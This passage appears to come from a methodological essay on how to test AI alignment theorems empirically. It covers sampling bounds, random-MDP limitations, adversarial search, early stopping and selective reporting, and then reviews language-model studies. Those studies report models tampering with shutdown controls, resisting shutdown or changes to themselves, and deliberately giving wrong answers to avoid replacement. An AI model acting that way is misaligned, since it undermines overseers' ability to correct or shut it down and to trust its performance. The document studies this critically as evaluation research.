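Suppose an experimenter draws 300 environments independently and the theorem's conclusion holds in all of them. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is 0.99%. The experimenter can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have done n operations without a particular complication use 3/n as a rough 95% upper limit on its rate.

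The 1% applies only to environments drawn from the same distribution. Suppose the conclusion fails whenever an environment contains a one-way door, and the experimenter's program puts such a door in one environment in a thousand. Then there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 environments has one. If a fifth of the environments where people use the agent have one-way doors, the failure rate in use is 20%.

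The draws must also be independent. If the 300 runs are ten runs in each of 30 environments, and runs in the same environment always have the same outcome, there are only 30 independent draws and the upper limit rises to 9.5%. The 110 agents in *General agents contain world models* all shared one random environment, so they count as a single draw, and one success only shows that the failure rate is below 95%.

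### Random matrices and real environments

*Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019) describes a common way to generate random MDPs, in which the transition probabilities for each state and action are drawn uniformly from all lists of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. Karwowski and colleagues did the same but fixed the number of states that end the episode.

Such environments have very little structure. With 100 states, even the most likely result of an action has a probability of about 5% on average. No action reliably leads to a particular state, and there are no corridors or locked doors.

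This matters for theorems about shutdown. Suppose one of the 100 states is shutdown and the agent has four actions in every other state. An agent that acts at random has a 1 in 100 chance of shutdown per step. One that always takes the action least likely to lead to shutdown reduces the average risk to 1 in 397, so it still shuts down after about 400 steps. In a gridworld, it could stay away from the off switch forever. An experimenter who used only random matrices would find that every agent eventually shuts down, even those that try to avoid it.

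Garnet problems, another common choice, allow each action only a few possible results. *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (2016) describes them as abstract but still representative of practical problems. That seems doubtful for problems that involve distance. With 1,024 states, four actions and eight possible results per action, an agent can reach almost any state from almost any other in about three steps. A 32-by-32 grid has the same number of states, but crossing it from corner to corner takes 62 steps.

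Experimenters can depend less on any one method of generating environments by using several. *A Globally Convergent Line-Search Quasi-Newton Method for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tests an algorithm on four families of environments, including sparse Garnets and chains of loosely connected clusters. The main comparison has 32 test problems but only 16 sets of transition probabilities, because each set is used with two discount factors. There is only one random draw per family and size.

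Another approach is to change one feature gradually. *Pragmatic Communication for Remote Control of Finite-State Markov Processes* (2024) starts with an environment where each action has only one possible result, then spreads the probability over more and more neighboring states. It avoids fully random environments because the results would be hard to compare and interpret. The same method could test how well the conclusions of the power-seeking theorems hold as an environment loses its exact symmetry.

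### Sampling or searching

An average can look good even when some cases are disastrous. If an agent earns 1 in a normal episode and loses 1,000 in one episode out of 110,000, its average is still 0.99. A test of 1,000 episodes has a 99% chance of missing the disaster.

The failure rate in this example comes from *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), in which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to stand and simulated cars to drive, then compared random testing with a deliberate search for failures. Because the finished agents rarely failed, the researchers trained a network to predict failures using data from earlier versions of the same agents, which failed more often. They then sampled many starting positions and ran the finished agent only from the one the network rated riskiest.

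| Task | Episodes to find a failure by random testing | Episodes by search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |

(Medians over five agents.)

Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the 300,000 used in training, to have a 95% chance of finding a humanoid failure. The search is much faster, but it assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures.

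A search can show that failures exist, but not how common they are. Uesato and colleagues estimated how often failures occur by weighting the results. If a tester tries a risky starting position 100 times as often as it would naturally occur, each failure from that position counts as a hundredth of a failure.

Testing a worst-case theorem requires a search for bad cases, because random errors would almost never produce one like Tětek and colleagues' policy, which fails only after step 66. A search that finds no bad cases is still weak evidence that none exist, because it may have missed them.

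Developers of language-model tests now search in a similar way. Bloom, an open-source tool from 2025, generates behavioral tests automatically, and *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted some of its scenarios for a benchmark of self-preservation. The failure rate on scenarios chosen to provoke failures is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

### Training that stops before the limit

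Suppose a theorem guarantees that a learner will eventually prefer the better of two actions, which pay out 50% and 51% of the time. After 500 tries of each, the better action has the higher average in only about 62% of runs. Raising this to 98% takes about 20,000 tries of each. An experiment that stopped after 1,000 steps would therefore show results little better than chance, which is consistent with the theorem because it only guarantees what the learner eventually prefers.

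*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example. Baird's counterexample is an environment with seven states, designed in 1995 to make a standard learning method diverge. A later method, emphatic TD, should converge on it in theory, but its estimates vary so much that in practice it converges very poorly. Conversely, holding the learning targets fixed for a while seems to cure the divergence, although there is no theoretical reason to expect this.

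To tell slow learning from a failed prediction, an experimenter can compare the learner with an exact solution and a random policy. If the exact solution shows the effect and the learner is moving toward it, the learner may only need more training, but more training won't help if the exact solution doesn't show the effect.

### Assumptions that the program shares with the proof

Suppose a theorem implies that an agent will never tamper with its reward, and we test it in a simulated world where no action can affect how reward is computed. A million runs will produce no tampering. The rule of three then puts the tampering rate below 3 in a million with 95% confidence, but this is not evidence for the theorem, because tampering was impossible in every run.

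Most simulations in the earlier sections share some assumption with the theorem in this way. The random environment in *General agents contain world models* was finite, stationary and fully visible to the agent, as the theorem requires, so the experiment relaxed only the assumption about the agent's competence. In Karwowski and colleagues' runs, the true reward was a fixed function of the state, so the results could not show what happens when people's preferences change, whether or not the agent causes the change.

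*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that power-seeking is "proven or measured in the settings where proof and measurement are currently possible". Those measurements include gridworlds, but a gridworld program with optimal agents, such as Harris's, adds little independent support to the proof.

A practical check is to ask, for each assumption, which line of the program would have to change to violate it. There may be no such line for the assumption that the agent pursues the reward it receives.

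### Choices made after seeing the results

Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known 2018 comparison between two learning algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic and DDPG. The original paper reported five runs. They did 30, and Soft Actor-Critic did worse on average and varied more than in the published results. Its average matched the published one only after they added 10,000 steps of random exploration, which appeared in the original code but not in the paper. The spread came closest to the published one when they kept only the best five of the 30 runs.

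This shows how much selecting runs can raise a reported score, though it doesn't prove that the original team selected its runs. If runs differ only by luck and their scores are normally distributed, the best five of 30 will average about 1.4 standard deviations above the true mean. Patterson and colleagues also found that the original paper had understated DDPG's performance, possibly because of a bug in how the program handled the end of an episode.

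In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) invented a prediction method with no expected advantage and tested it in a simulation whose plan they had registered beforehand. They then showed how easily departing from good practice could make it appear better than established methods. Trying many variations is enough to make a false success likely. If each of 20 independent settings has a 5% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one is 64%.

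An experimenter simulating an alignment theorem must choose many settings, including the reward distribution, the discount factor, the size of the environment and when training stops. In the left-right example, changing the range of end states raised the result from 50% to 63%. Registering these choices in advance, as Pawel and colleagues recommend, would prevent the experimenter from picking the more striking number.

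People who test their own ideas also tend to get favorable results. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* compares how new methods did in the papers that introduced them and in later papers by neutral researchers. New methods beat older ones in 18 of 19 introductory papers (95%), but in only 64% of neutral comparisons. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* suggests several reasons. For example, researchers may choose data on which their method does well, or tune the method to the data they used to develop it.

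These figures come from comparisons of rival methods. A theorem's author may not be competing with anyone, but has a similar incentive if they want the theorem to matter. Karwowski and colleagues tested their own stopping rule, and Thornley and colleagues tested their own reward function. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* describes a neutral study as one whose main purpose is the comparison, whose authors have no favorite, and whose data and measures have a rational basis. For an alignment theorem, a good start would be to have someone other than the theorem's author choose the environments.

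### Language models during training

Experiments on trained language models avoid several of these idealizations. Experimenters do not have to list the model's states or assume that it pursues its reward. But it is harder to say which theorem, if any, such an experiment tests.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) asked in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* whether reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to express goals such as avoiding shutdown. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released versions saved at many points in training. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. The 16 versions tested all answered the same 76 prompts. GPT-4o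 judged whether each answer showed the behavior being tested, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a second judge.

| Version | Flagged answers out of 76 | Share | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 | 25.0% | 75% |
| After paired answers | 29 | 38.2% | 64% |
| RLVR, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 66% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 55% |
| RLVR, step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 62% |
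| RLVR, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 78% |
| RLVR, final | 9 | 11.8% | 88% |

The paper describes an early rise followed by a fall, and the evidence for the fall is stronger. Between the first version and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing flagged answers and three started. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The rate of flagged answers also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

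The peak at step 200 is much less certain. Most of the rise happened before reinforcement learning began, and the peak is only six answers above the level at that point. It is also the highest of 13 intermediate versions, so some of its height is probably luck. The judges agreed on 55% of answers at step 200, while two judges whose verdicts were unrelated would agree on 46% to 54%, whatever share the second one flagged.

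The final score may also be low because the experimenters cut off answers at 1,024 tokens. If the later versions write longer reasoning, more of their answers may have ended before they reached a plan.

The study refutes the simple extrapolation that more reinforcement learning always brings more talk of self-preservation or deception, but it doesn't test the power-seeking theorems. Alparslan and colleagues point out that checking a mathematical answer gives a model little reason to acquire resources, and that a flagged answer doesn't show that the model has a corresponding goal.

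### Language models with tools

Two other 2026 studies looked at what models do rather than what they write. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a model has to finish its analyses before a virtual machine shuts down, and the shortcut is to tamper with the shutdown controls. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these.

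The most informative part is a set of matched versions, each with 210 runs.

| Version | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |

The last two rows come closest to the idea of an instrumental goal, because permission is the same in both and only usefulness changes. Telling the models that the task was critical had no effect. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say the results are consistent with instrumental incentives partly causing the behavior but do not confirm the instrumental convergence thesis.

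Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut in 168 runs each. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on each model's rate at about 1.8%. But the runs come from only seven tasks, and if each task counts as one observation, the limit is about 35%.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark produced much higher rates. In its 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives an agent a decision to make about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or give up access to a system. Across 15 models, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the episodes with self-preservation, the person didn't get the outcome they needed.

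The 5.1% and 26.4% figures don't contradict each other, because the two studies measure different behavior, and Zhang and colleagues set eight pressures toward self-preservation high in their basic scenarios. Replacing the threat of deletion with a restriction cut the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the needed outcome from 24% to 12%. Elstner, summarizing a related 2026 study, reports near-zero rates of scheming in realistic settings but high rates when prompts were designed to encourage agency.

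The definition of delay also matters. Zhang and colleagues count an agent as delaying when it hands a delegated decision back to the person, which Claude Haiku 5.5 did in 43% of its cases. In the off-switch game, however, a safe robot leaves the decision to the human. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that deferring can be reasonable.

### Do these tests measure what the theorems define?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies and concludes that neither can distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger. Matched comparisons partly address this problem. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, and in 5% when it would not. But agents resisted a cost cut at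 least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent itself (51%).

Even a clear case of self-preservation would say little about the power-seeking theorems, because they count something else.

| Source | What it counts | What it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking theorems | Reward functions that favor keeping options open | The agent's goal |
| Alparslan and colleagues | Answers that a judge flags | The amount of training |
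| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Runs in which a model takes a shortcut | Permission, usefulness and other conditions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Episodes in which an agent resists a change to itself | The type of decision and the pressures |

None of the three studies trains models on shuffled goals. A theorem about most reward functions is consistent with a model either accepting or resisting shutdown. In the left-right example, seeing one agent go right favors the theorem's probability of 2/3 over an even chance by odds of only 4 to 3.

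*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses empowerment, a measure closer to POWER. Empowerment is the amount of information an agent's actions carry about later states, so it is high when the agent can steer events. If rewards are uniformly distributed, higher empowerment means a higher expected reward. However, empowerment measures how much influence an agent has, which the agent may not have sought.

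A direct test would train copies of a small model on different shufflings of the same rewards. If the environment resembled the left-right example, about 70 copies would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 2/3 from a rate of 1/2 at the 5% significance level.
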